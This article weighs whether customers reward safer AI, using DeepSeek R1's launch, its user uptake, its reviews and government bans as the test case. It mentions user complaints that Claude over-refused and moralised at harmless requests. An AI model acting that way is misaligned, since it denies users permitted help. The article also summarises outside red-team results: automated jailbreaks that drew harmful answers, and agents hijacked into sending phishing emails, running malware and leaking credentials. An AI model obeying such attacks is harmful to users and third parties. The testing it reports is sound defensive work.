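# Commercial success of AI models released with minimal safeguards

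## The claim that customers make AI companies match the safest rival

"Race to the top" is the theory that an AI company with strict safety practices can, by doing well in the market, push its rivals to adopt equally strict ones. These practices include safeguards, such as refusal training, content filters and limits on access, which stop a model from giving harmful output or stop people from misusing it. The safety leader is the company with the strictest practices at a given time. Most observers have considered this to be Anthropic, the San Francisco company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and that makes the Claude chatbot. Anthropic is also the theory's main proponent.

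In the version of the theory that matters most for business, customers prefer safer AI, so a company that neglects safety has to match the safest rival or lose sales. Two companies are a rough test of this, because both won users quickly with models they had released with little published safety work.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases its models as open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them outside the developer's control. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company to go "toe to toe" with the leading American developers. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, offers its chatbot, Grok, through a separate app and inside Musk's social network X. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei cited Grok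 as an example of a model that had already gone wrong.

### What Anthropic has claimed

Anthropic's case began in September 2023, when Amodei told Fortune (2023) that many of Claude's early customers were enterprises that cared a lot about having a model that did nothing unpredictable and did not make facts up. By mid-2024 the company had made safety a business strategy. In *Inside Anthropic*, a profile for *Time*, Perrigo quotes Jack Clark, the co-founder in charge of policy, on the company's "essential bet": "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money."

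Amodei gave a fuller statement that November, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He said that everyone loses in a race to the bottom. In a race to the top, he said, companies compete "to engage in good practices", and it doesn't matter who wins as long as they copy what the others do well. He expected the pressure to come from customers, the public and people deciding where to work.

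The most pointed commercial version of this claim came in April 2025, when Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay on research into the inner workings of AI models, that Anthropic would try to turn this research into "a unique advantage" in industries that need explanations for decisions. He added that competitors who disliked that prospect should invest more in the research too. Anthropic has since written the idea into its list of company values. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* includes "Ignite a race to the top on safety" and says of safety that "the market agrees".

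Amodei's most frequent example is the spread of safety frameworks, which are companies' written policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. By Amodei's account, customers had little to do with this. In the interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he said that people inside the rival companies were already trying to put out such policies, and that Anthropic's example gave them "permission" to press the case with their leaders. He thought it helped that Anthropic was a strong commercial competitor, but a company can copy a successful rival's policy without having lost customers over safety.

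Staff, regulators and reputation can each push AI companies to match a safer rival, separately from customers. Perrigo reports that Anthropic hoped its voluntary policy would eventually inspire binding rules. DeepSeek and xAI are poor evidence about these other pressures. The number of people who installed DeepSeek's app is fairly direct evidence of what customers will tolerate, but very little evidence of whether a researcher at Google can win an internal argument or whether a legislature will copy one company's policy into law.

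Amodei has not claimed that competition is enough, either. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that having three safe companies out of five does not help, because the danger from the other two is an externality, a harm that falls on people who neither bought nor sold the product. He also said that nobody should trust AI companies, including his own, to keep to voluntary plans without monitoring. In June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic called for binding audits of the most advanced models. The claim is therefore only that customers push companies toward safety hard enough to change what a lagging company does.

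### Four premises

The customer version comes down to four premises:

1. Buyers can tell safer AI products from less safe ones.
2. They prefer the safer product enough to switch to it.
3. For the company that lags, the lost business outweighs what safety costs in money and delay.
4. That company responds by matching upward, which means adopting stricter practice because a rival has it, and does not compete on price, openness or permissiveness instead.

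Weakness in one premise weakens the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company earns $1 billion a year, 30% of it from buyers who can see that a rival's product is safer, and that a fifth of those buyers care enough to leave. The company loses $60 million a year. If stricter testing would cost it $20 million a year in salaries and another $100 million in sales lost to later launches, it does better without the testing. Even if the testing cost less than $60 million, a price cut might win the same customers back for less.

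Some buyers seem able to tell which models are safer. Kahn (2025) reports in the *Fortune* profile *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* that Salesforce customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed the company towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support their view.

However, Anthropic's sales argument uses "safety" to cover both reliability and resistance to misuse, and customers have good information only about reliability. Anthropic's former head of sales, Kate Jensen, told Kahn that customers want to know whether the model does what they asked, which is a question of reliability. A bank will soon notice if a model invents a figure, but it cannot easily tell whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen. Developers struggle with this too. Amodei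 told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it.

It is harder to establish whether buyers would switch for safety, because they have many other reasons to switch. The headline on Kahn's article credits safety for Anthropic's growth, and Amodei says in the article that "businesses value trust and reliability". But most of the customers in it give other reasons for choosing Claude. The design company Figma chose it for one product because it wrote better code. Microsoft found it better at spreadsheets and presentations, and IBM liked how it handled old programming languages. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had also built Claude into its cloud service, which made it easy to buy. The Salesforce account is the clearest case of customers who wanted Claude because it was safer, and it comes from a business partner.

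There is some evidence from consumers too. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (March 2026) reports that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store chart in the days after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. This suggests some people reward restraint. But the restraint concerned military use and came during a very public quarrel with the Trump administration, so people could have installed Claude that week without any view on which chatbot was safer to use.

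Other users want less of the caution that safety work produces. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei responded to complaints that Claude refused harmless requests and moralised at paying customers. He attributed them to a "vocal minority" and said that most frustrated users wanted better code. He may well be right about the proportions, but the people complaining would see a product with weaker safeguards as an improvement.

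Amodei expects business customers to do more than consumers to push AI companies toward safety. He told Kahn that companies that depend on consumers tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which rewards addictive products. Both DeepSeek and xAI first became known through consumer apps. A consumer boom for a product with weak safeguards is therefore stronger evidence against a general claim about customers than against a claim about banks and hospitals.

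Anthropic's history supplies the best example of what safety can cost a company. It finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back for further testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted roughly six months and had "real commercial consequences"; Perrigo estimates that it probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Salaries for safety researchers are small by comparison. Amodei compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, the game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better by cooperating. He told Perrigo that the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes responsible ones. He wanted Anthropic to change this, so the customer version of the theory describes his goal at least as much as anything he had observed.

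A lagging company can also compete on price instead of matching the safest rival. Kahn notes that rival models cost considerably less than Claude and that several Chinese companies gave strong coding models away. In late 2025, enterprises were still willing to pay extra for slightly better accuracy, but Kahn expected them to become less willing as the models became more alike.

Openness is a more awkward alternative for the theory because its defenders regard it as a form of safety. When Fortune (2025) asked the chipmaker Nvidia about Amodei's race to the top, Nvidia replied that the open-source community was making AI safer and that Anthropic was lobbying against it. A company that takes this view can release open weights and believe that it has already responded to the safety leader. Competition can also lead companies to relax their practices because a rival's are weaker, and the safety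 leader may do the same. Axios reported that Anthropic had just narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model.

### What "minimal safeguards" can mean

People who say that a company released a model with minimal safeguards may have any of three different failings in mind.

Missing safety documentation is the easiest sign of minimal safeguards to check. This documentation describes a model's risks and tests, usually in a system card or model card published at launch, so anyone can see that day whether it exists. If it is missing, the company may still have run tests, but outsiders cannot judge them.

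Outsiders find weak safeguards in the model itself by attacking it. Kahn describes a strong set of safeguards at Anthropic. The company removes some material, such as papers on dangerous viruses, from the training data, and trains Claude on a written set of principles. Separate AI models check Claude's answers and screen users' prompts for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. A team also investigates users whose prompts look suspicious. Much of this protection is lost with open weights, because a developer's filters and account checks protect only the copies it runs itself.

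The last failing is the lack of a working safety framework. Amodei described Anthropic's framework on the Lex Fridman Podcast as a set of if-then commitments. The company tests each new model for certain dangerous abilities, such as helping someone without state backing build a biological weapon. If a model has one of these abilities, the company must add filters for that subject and protect the model against theft before release. A framework works only if someone runs the tests and the results can delay a launch, and publishing one doesn't guarantee either.

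These failings can occur separately. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and publish nothing about it. It can publish a framework and then launch a model with no system card, or issue a frank system card for a model that is easy to jailbreak. This matters for the premise that buyers can tell which products are safer. Ordinary users encounter the safeguards whenever a model refuses a request. Few will open a system card, although the purchasing department of a large bank might, and outsiders can see little of a framework's effect until a company follows it to its own disadvantage or breaks it. Customers who ignore a missing document might still object to a model that harmed them.

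### Measures of commercial success

"Success" is nearly as vague a term as "safeguards". Reports on AI companies use six measures of it, and a company can look strong on one and weak on another.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | New installs of an app, often given as a rank in a store's chart | Whether people keep using the app; use through a website or through other software |
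| Daily-user share | An app's daily active users divided by those of a chosen group of chatbot apps | Apps outside the group; business use; growth in users when rivals grow faster |
| Web visits | Visits to a chatbot's site, usually an outside estimate | Use in apps; how many different people the visits represent; whether anyone pays |
| Paying subscribers | People on a paid plan | Free users; most business customers; whether subscribers to a bundle wanted the chatbot |
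| Revenue | Money from customers, often a recent month multiplied by twelve | Losses; use that brings in no money, including most use of open weights |
| Business adoption | The share of firms in a sample that pay for a given AI product | How much each firm spends; firms unlike those in the sample; free use |

Companies can rank differently depending on the measure used, as figures Kahn collected in late 2025 show. OpenAI had 800 million weekly users, while news accounts put Claude's at tens of millions. Yet Anthropic reported $3.1 billion in revenue from its API, the interface through which other companies build a model into their own software, compared with OpenAI's $2.9 billion. In a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, Anthropic had about a third of the enterprise market and OpenAI a quarter. OpenAI disputed the result, pointing to its more than one million business customers.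 Anthropic claimed 300,000. Revenue figures also leave out spending. Anthropic was on course for annualised sales of nearly $10 billion, but also to consume $2.8 billion more cash in the year than it took in.

Amodei confirmed in the interview transcribed by The Singju Post that most of Anthropic's sales came through the API, so a comparison of consumer apps leaves out the larger part of its business. None of the six measures would count firms that download DeepSeek's open weights and run them on their own machines. Those firms pay DeepSeek nothing and never open its app or website, but they have still chosen its model over a safer rival's.

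## The launch of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and code. OpenAI had started the trend a few months earlier with o1. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) claimed performance "on par with OpenAI-o1" and offered R1 through its website, through an API and as open weights. The note covers prices, licensing and benchmark results but does not mention safety.

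### What DeepSeek published about safety

Two longer documents accompanied the release, a technical paper and a model card. The paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes teaching a model to reason through reinforcement learning. The model tries many answers, and a reward signal strengthens the habits that led to good ones. Safety comes up in two places.

One paragraph of the DeepSeek-R1 paper describes some safety training in the last stage of the model's development. Once the model could reason, the team ran another round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful, using reward models, which are separate AI models trained to predict which answers people prefer. The team scored only the final summary for helpfulness, but also scored the working for harmlessness, to "identify and mitigate any potential risks, biases, or harmful content".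 This was sensible, because R1 shows users its working and a dangerous recipe is as usable there as in the answer. But the paper doesn't specify what the team counted as harmful, how much of the training dealt with it, or how the model behaved afterwards.

R1 did worse than DeepSeek's previous model, V3, on a test of short factual questions in Chinese, answering 63.7% correctly against V3's 68.0%. Guo and colleagues attribute this mainly to R1's tendency to refuse certain questions after "safety RL", and say it could have scored over 70% without that training. This lower score is the only measured effect of safety training in their paper.

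The DeepSeek-R1 paper contains no safety test results. Its main table has 21 rows of scores for English, Chinese, code and mathematics, none of which measures whether R1 refuses dangerous requests or resists jailbreaks. The paper reports no tests of whether R1 could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system, and no testing by outsiders. It lists weaknesses such as mixing languages and sensitivity to the wording of prompts, but no risk of misuse. DeepSeek was more open about its methods. The paper sets out the training algorithm in equations and describes two approaches that the company tried and abandoned.

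R1 was one of eight models that DeepSeek released that day. R1-Zero, an experimental version of the same size, learned from rewards for correct answers and correct formatting, and the paper describes no harmlessness training for it. The other six were smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, which DeepSeek retrained on about 800,000 sample answers, a process called distillation. Guo and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning stage for these six because they only wanted to show that distillation worked. According to the paper, then, seven of the eight models never went through the stage in which DeepSeek trained R1 to be harmless. Some caution may have carried over to the six from the original Qwen and Llama models or from the sample answers, but DeepSeek published no measurement of it.

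The smaller models matter because far more people can run them. R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs a rack of specialised chips, while the smallest distilled model has 1.5 billion and fits on an ordinary laptop. The models that were easiest to run at home, where none of DeepSeek's filters applied, were among those with the least documented safety training.

A later copy of the model card DeepSeek posted on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, has benchmark scores, download links, recommended settings and licence terms, but no safety section. To get the best performance from the model, DeepSeek advises users in the card not to use a system prompt, the standing instructions in which a business would normally tell a chatbot what to avoid. The card has no guidance on what a business should do instead.

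### A system card from the same month

On 31 January, eleven days after R1, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The *o3 mini system card* covers OpenAI's own safety evaluations, red teaming by outsiders (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and tests under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

Under that framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk in several areas. It could deploy a model only if the model scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it scored High or below. o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for "model autonomy", because of its improved coding and research engineering. OpenAI added that the model still did poorly on tests of real machine-learning research, which might let a model improve itself, and that a High rating would have required better results.

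Readers of the o3-mini system card therefore learn that the model had become riskier in one respect, and which rating would have prevented its release. DeepSeek's documents include neither. This does not prove that o3-mini was safer, because OpenAI designed and graded the tests itself, and a model rated Medium could still be released. But the card shows that someone at OpenAI had to check for certain dangers before release, and it gives outsiders specific claims to dispute.

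OpenAI's deployment rule uses the score after safeguards, which makes sense for a company that runs the model on its own servers and can keep the safeguards switched on. But DeepSeek released R1's weights under a licence that allows any modification, so anyone with the skill and hardware could train the refusals out. A fair assessment of R1 would have had to measure what the model could do with its safeguards removed, which is a harder test to pass. DeepSeek disclosed more about safety later, so that information was not available to people who installed the app in January.

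### How quickly people took it up

Many people installed the free DeepSeek app. It had come out on 11 January, nine days before R1, according to KrASIA's *DeepSeek hit 33.7 million users in January*. Estimates of its downloads and use come from three market-research firms: Appfigures and Sensor Tower, which track app stores, and Aicpb.com, which tracks the use of AI products. The main accounts of their figures are the KrASIA article, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India*, and an Appfigures article by Ariel (2025), *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT*.

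| Date in 2025 | DeepSeek's app | ChatGPT's app, for comparison | Firm behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 23 January | Over 1 million downloads since launch | – | Appfigures |
| From 26 January | First in Apple's App Store; most downloaded app across 140 markets | – | Appfigures |
| From 28 January | First in the US Google Play store | – | Sensor Tower |
| First 18 days | 16 million downloads | 9 million after its own release | Sensor Tower |
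| January | 22.2 million daily users | 53.2 million | Aicpb.com |
| January | 33.7 million monthly users | 349.4 million | Aicpb.com |

The great majority of the app's early downloads seem to have come within about five days. Appfigures had counted a little over a million by 23 January, and Sensor Tower counted 16 million in the app's first 18 days, which ended around 28 January if it launched on the 11th. The two firms use different methods, so the comparison is rough.

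The comparison with ChatGPT's downloads somewhat overstates DeepSeek's relative popularity. OpenAI released its app in May 2023 only for iPhones, and at first just in the United States, when many people were already used to the website. DeepSeek's app was available on both iPhones and Android phones in many countries within its first two weeks.

The daily-user figure is harder to believe. KrASIA presents 22.2 million as an average for January and also gives an average of 21.6 million for the app's first 20 days. An app with about a million downloads on its thirteenth day can't have averaged 21.6 million daily users over its first 20. Appfigures leaves out China's independent app stores, so it could miss many users, but KrASIA reports that 70% of the app's users were outside China. The number is probably from the last days of the month, when interest was highest. If so, DeepSeek at its peak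 had roughly two-fifths as many daily mobile users as ChatGPT, and about a tenth as many users over the whole month. Both figures exclude website users.

Most of the new users were not American. Appfigures estimated that India accounted for 15.6% of downloads, the largest share of any country, though its count misses much of China. The United States accounted for 4.3% in KrASIA's breakdown by country, but DeepSeek still overtook every other app there. Ariel's article of 24 January had ranked it second in the US App Store, behind ChatGPT. Google's Gemini was 29th, Microsoft's Copilot was 344th, and Grok and Claude were not in the top 500.

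Claude's absence matters for the race to the top because DeepSeek could hardly take app users from Anthropic, the safety leader, which had few. OpenAI had the most to lose in the app stores. The January estimates do not cover API use, which accounted for most of Anthropic's sales.

### Why people chose it

The simplest explanation is that DeepSeek's model was free. ChatGPT also had a free version, but OpenAI kept o1 for subscribers, who paid $20 a month for the Plus plan or $200 for Pro. DeepSeek gave everyone a comparable model for free. In Appfigures' study of app-store reviews, reported in Ariel (2025), *This Is What Users Really Think About DeepSeek, China’s ChatGPT Rival*, 14% of DeepSeek's positive reviews mentioned switching from ChatGPT to save money, which gives this explanation some direct support. Complaints about ChatGPT's price had also been growing before DeepSeek arrived, from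 21% of its negative reviews in January 2024 to 30% a year later.

For developers, who pay by the token (a token is a word or part of a word), the gap was larger still.

| Price per million tokens at R1's launch | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.55 | $15.00 |
| Input already stored from an earlier request | $0.14 | $7.50 |
| Output | $2.19 | $60.00 |

A company paid $2.74 to send R1 a million new tokens and receive a million back. The same usage cost $75 with o1, about 27 times as much. The difference gave businesses a strong reason to try R1, although the January figures do not show how many did. It cannot directly explain the app's popularity, because the app was free.

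Skimping on safety is unlikely to explain more than a small part of DeepSeek's low prices. Testing before launch is a one-off expense, whereas the price of every token has to cover the computing needed to produce it. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any given token, which greatly reduces that computing. Skipping safety tests may have saved DeepSeek time, and when Anthropic held back the first Claude, the delay hurt it more than the expense did. But DeepSeek has not indicated how long such tests would have taken.

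R1 also performed well. DeepSeek's claim that it matched OpenAI's o1 is well supported for mathematics and competitive programming. The claim is weaker in other areas, even on the figures in the paper *DeepSeek-R1*, which uses OpenAI's own reported scores for o1.

| Test | R1 | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% | 16.0% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 | 717 |
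| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 49.2% | 48.9% | 50.8% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 53.3% | 61.7% | 45.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% | 28.4% |

Only the last column bears on safety. R1 beat Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 19 of the 21 rows of the full table, by an enormous margin in mathematics, partly because Claude was not a reasoning model. Someone who picked R1 over Claude in January 2025 got a model with worse safety documentation that was much stronger at mathematics. That choice is very weak evidence of what the person would have done if the two models had been equally capable.

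Open weights are a weaker explanation for the app's success, because people chatting on a phone don't benefit from being able to download a 671-billion-parameter model. They matter more to businesses, because the MIT License, one of the most permissive licences, lets a company sell products built on R1, alter the model and train other models on its answers. A company that did not want to send its data to China could also run R1 on its own machines, which removed one of the main objections to using it.

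R1's visible reasoning may have appealed to some users. DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, emphasised in *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* that R1 displayed its reasoning steps, whereas o1 hid them. One user, Ariel, wrote "I really like the way it reasons," but Appfigures' breakdown of the reviews doesn't show how many others agreed.

News coverage fits the timing of the downloads best. The app had been out for nine days before R1 and about two weeks before the rush, but most of the downloads came within a few days, as DeepSeek's rise was shaking stock markets around the world. Bloomberg reported that investors had taken that rise to mean companies could build popular AI apps without enormous spending on hardware. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reported that the claim attracting the most attention was that DeepSeek had achieved this kind of reasoning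 at low cost. Price and performance therefore drew news coverage, which brought in users, and the sight of a Chinese app at the top of the American charts drew more coverage. The available figures don't show how many of the 16 million downloads came from each of these causes.

None of these accounts mentions weak safeguards as an attraction. People seem to have come for a free and capable chatbot, and the app reached first place despite the missing safety documentation. By the time of Bloomberg's report, hundreds of companies and government contractors had blocked DeepSeek, though they did so as a cybersecurity precaution.

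### What users complained about

User reviews are the closest thing to direct evidence of whether ordinary users noticed safety. Appfigures compared reviews of DeepSeek and ChatGPT in early February and found that 83% of DeepSeek's were positive, compared with 89% of ChatGPT's.

| Subject of the review | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| *Share of positive reviews* | | |
| Helpfulness | 31% | 36% |
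| Ease of use | 29% | 23% |
| Speed | 21% | 15% |
| Creativity | 10% | 17% |
| Accuracy | 9% | 9% |
| *Share of negative reviews* | | |
| Censorship and privacy | 37% | – |
| Trouble logging in | 20% | 12% |
| Slowness | 20% | 10% |

Censorship and privacy were the most common complaint, raised in 37% of negative reviews. If every review that wasn't positive was negative, 17% were negative, so about 6% of all reviews raised either concern. By a similar calculation, nearly 12% of all reviews mentioned leaving ChatGPT to save money, about twice the share that raised censorship or privacy.

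Neither worry is about misuse. The privacy complaints came from people uneasy about their conversations being stored on servers in China. They had some reason to be, since KrASIA reported that researchers at the security company Wiz had found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database containing chat histories. But a leak of this kind harms the user, and a company could fix it completely while its chatbot still gave bomb-making advice to anyone who asked.

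Users who complained about censorship were annoyed that DeepSeek refused to discuss some topics, which is the opposite of asking for more safeguards. Chinese regulations that took effect in August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. They also prohibit some material that companies elsewhere try to block, such as content promoting terrorism, but the main purpose of this censorship differs from that of safeguards against misuse. Refusing to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square protects the Chinese government from criticism but does nothing to stop a criminal from using the same model to write malware.

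Safeguards against misuse and political filtering are easy to confuse because developers can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents or dissidents in much the same way, and can call either one safety. The "safety RL" that lowered R1's score on a Chinese-language test may be an example. Guo and colleagues do not say which questions R1 refused, but the test consists of short factual questions, which are unlikely to include requests for help with a crime. Political filtering is the more likely explanation. If so, the one effect of safety training that DeepSeek measured had little to do with preventing misuse.

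Appfigures' published results have no category for dangerous answers, but this doesn't prove that users wouldn't care about them. Ariel does not give the number of reviews or explain how Appfigures sorted them, so a few such complaints could have gone unreported. People who didn't install DeepSeek because they thought it unsafe never reviewed it. Most of the people likely to discover that a chatbot will help with a crime wanted that help, so they have no reason to leave a one-star review. Their victims, if there are any, may never learn which chatbot was involved. R1's reviews in February 2025 would probably have looked much the same even if it had been very dangerous.

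## DeepSeek after safety tests and government bans

People who installed DeepSeek's app in January 2025 had almost no information about its safety, so their choice shows little about how customers treat a model they know has weak safeguards. Outside researchers soon published safety tests, and governments began banning the app. If customers leave a product when they learn its safeguards are weak, DeepSeek should have lost users after the test results came out.

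### What outside testers found

The best-known early test came from Cisco, the networking company. Its AI security team, working with University of Pennsylvania researchers, drew 50 random requests from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. The team used an automated jailbreaking program to test several models on these requests, and R1 complied with all 50. The assessment cost less than $50.

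SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the other models tested. Futurism and Capacity reported the scores for Meta's and Anthropic's models.

| Model | Developer | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | OpenAI and Google | Between 36% and 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% |
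| o1 | OpenAI | 26% |

R1 was clearly worse than Claude and o1, but its 100% failure rate makes it look more unusual than it was. Llama failed 96% of the time, resisting two of 50 requests, and another random sample could easily have erased that difference. Llama also has open weights, and it comes from one of the largest American technology companies.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The test can't establish this because it measured only finished models, and Llama did nearly as badly without being a reasoning model. DeepSeek may have just put little effort into refusals. Cisco also stood to gain from the result, since it sells a product called AI Defense and its post advised businesses to buy third-party protection for their AI applications.

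A larger evaluation followed in September 2025 from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing commercial AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how CAISI compared DeepSeek and American models on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models were the original R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

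R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but it still answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI applied a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks for a user with tools such as email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and leaked login details.

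The hijacking result should matter more to customers than the jailbreak result, because an attacker who hijacks a company's agent steals that company's own passwords. The harm from a jailbroken chatbot is an externality, since it usually falls on someone other than the customer. Even a business that cares only about itself has a reason to avoid a model that is easy to hijack, so the market could reward better safeguards here.

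CAISI did this work under a presidential plan that required it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Officials might have chosen comparisons that favored American models, but the gap between 94% and 8% is very wide, and Cisco had already found R1 much easier to jailbreak than Claude or o1.

DeepSeek released its V4 models in 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published that May, covers only capability and cost. The most direct evidence on V4's safeguards comes from *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers found that V4 Pro refused every harmful request they made directly, but that their attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject they tested.

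NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives some indirect evidence about DeepSeek's V4, which CAISI included in the comparison. GLM-5.2, a rival Chinese model, answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but still far more often than the American ones. It also appeared more robust to jailbreaking and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models. V4 was therefore probably among the weaker models on both measures.

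More than a year after R1, nearly every determined attacker could still get past the safeguards of DeepSeek's newest model, V4 Pro. Ordinary users would have had trouble noticing, because the model would have firmly refused a dangerous question asked out of curiosity. They might reasonably have concluded that its safeguards were as good as any other company's.

### Why governments banned it

Several governments had restricted DeepSeek months before CAISI published anything. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, the US Defense Information Systems Agency banned it in January 2025. By mid-February, the legal blog Inside Global Tech (2025) had noted that the White House, Congress, federal agencies and states were acting quickly. It attributed this to worries about data security, given the app's sudden popularity and Chinese ownership, and compared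 them to the worries behind earlier federal restrictions on the telecoms company Huawei.

The restrictions had spread widely by October 2026. ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* and Reuters' *US bans Chinese AI firm DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) list them. A dash in the table means these accounts give no separate reason.

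| Government | Restriction | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Blocked access to the app; barred officials from using it | Protection of users' data; security risks |
| Taiwan and Belgium | Barred officials from using it | Security risks |
| Australia and South Korea | Banned it from government systems | – |
| Canada, Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands | Restricted its use by civil servants | – |
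| Texas, New York, Virginia and Tennessee | Banned it from state devices or systems | Data security |
| US Commerce Department | Banned it from staff devices in early 2025 | Safety of the department's information systems |
| US Congress | Restricted it on intelligence systems in late 2025 | – |
| US Department of Homeland Security | Ordered civilian agencies to remove it in 2026 | Data reaching China; spying; malware and other vulnerabilities |

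Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* quotes a staff email that told Commerce Department employees not to open any DeepSeek app or website, to keep the department's systems safe. Most of the restrictions apply only to people who work for a government, but Italy's measure reached the general public. SecurityWeek reported that measure as a way to protect users' data.

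The Homeland Security order gives the fullest reasons. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed it on 24 July 2026, but the department did not make it public until 19 October. The first reason is the location of DeepSeek's servers, because Chinese law gives the state broad access to private companies' systems and anything an American official types into the app could reach Chinese intelligence. The order also states that DeepSeek collects personal information when people create accounts, that researchers found serious vulnerabilities in its iPhone app, and that the models themselves may contain malware.

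These reasons fall into three groups:

- **Data protection**, which is about a company's handling of personal information. This was the main reason for Italy's block and part of the reason for the American bans.
- **National security**, which is about a foreign government reading official data or getting into official systems. This dominates the Homeland Security order and seems to explain most of the bans on government devices.
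- **Model behaviour**, which is about what the model says or helps people do. The one clear example is a warning in the Homeland Security order, reported by MeriTalk, that DeepSeek's models could generate inaccurate, biased or harmful content.

Governments banned DeepSeek almost entirely over data protection and national security. The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) summarizes the Homeland Security order as citing three risks: data transfer, intelligence collection, and malware or other vulnerabilities. Harmful answers are not among them. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence also issued orders, but gave no reasons in them, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

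Nearly all of these bans would have gone ahead even if DeepSeek had copied every one of Anthropic's safeguards in February 2025, because its servers would still have been in China. Meta's Llama had done almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test, and none of these orders covered it. The bans therefore gave DeepSeek very little reason to improve its safeguards, and gave other companies little reason to think they would lose government business over weak ones.

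The Homeland Security order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's models. This is harder to explain by the location of DeepSeek's servers, because a company can run the open weights on American machines and send nothing to China. For those products, the argument rests mainly on the risk of hidden malware and other vulnerabilities in the model. That risk concerns the security of the agency using the model, and has little to do with whether the model would help a criminal attack someone else.

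The order's wide scope gives it some commercial effect. According to The Legal 500, many federal contractors must now check their government work for DeepSeek products and report any they find within three business days. This gives a company that sells to civilian agencies a strong incentive to avoid the models altogether, however good its own filters are.

### What happened to usage

DeepSeek's share of visits to chatbot websites fell after its first months. The main estimates come from Similarweb, a web-traffic firm. Its figures in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* show DeepSeek falling from 6% in spring 2025 to 4% a year later. DeepSeek's share had already fallen to 3.7% by January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Gains Share As ChatGPT Declines In Similarweb Data*.

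DeepSeek's share has changed little since then. It was 3.2% in February (The Decoder, *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping*), 3.74% in the spring (The Decoder, *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth*) and 3.4% in September (Infobae, *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados*, 2026).

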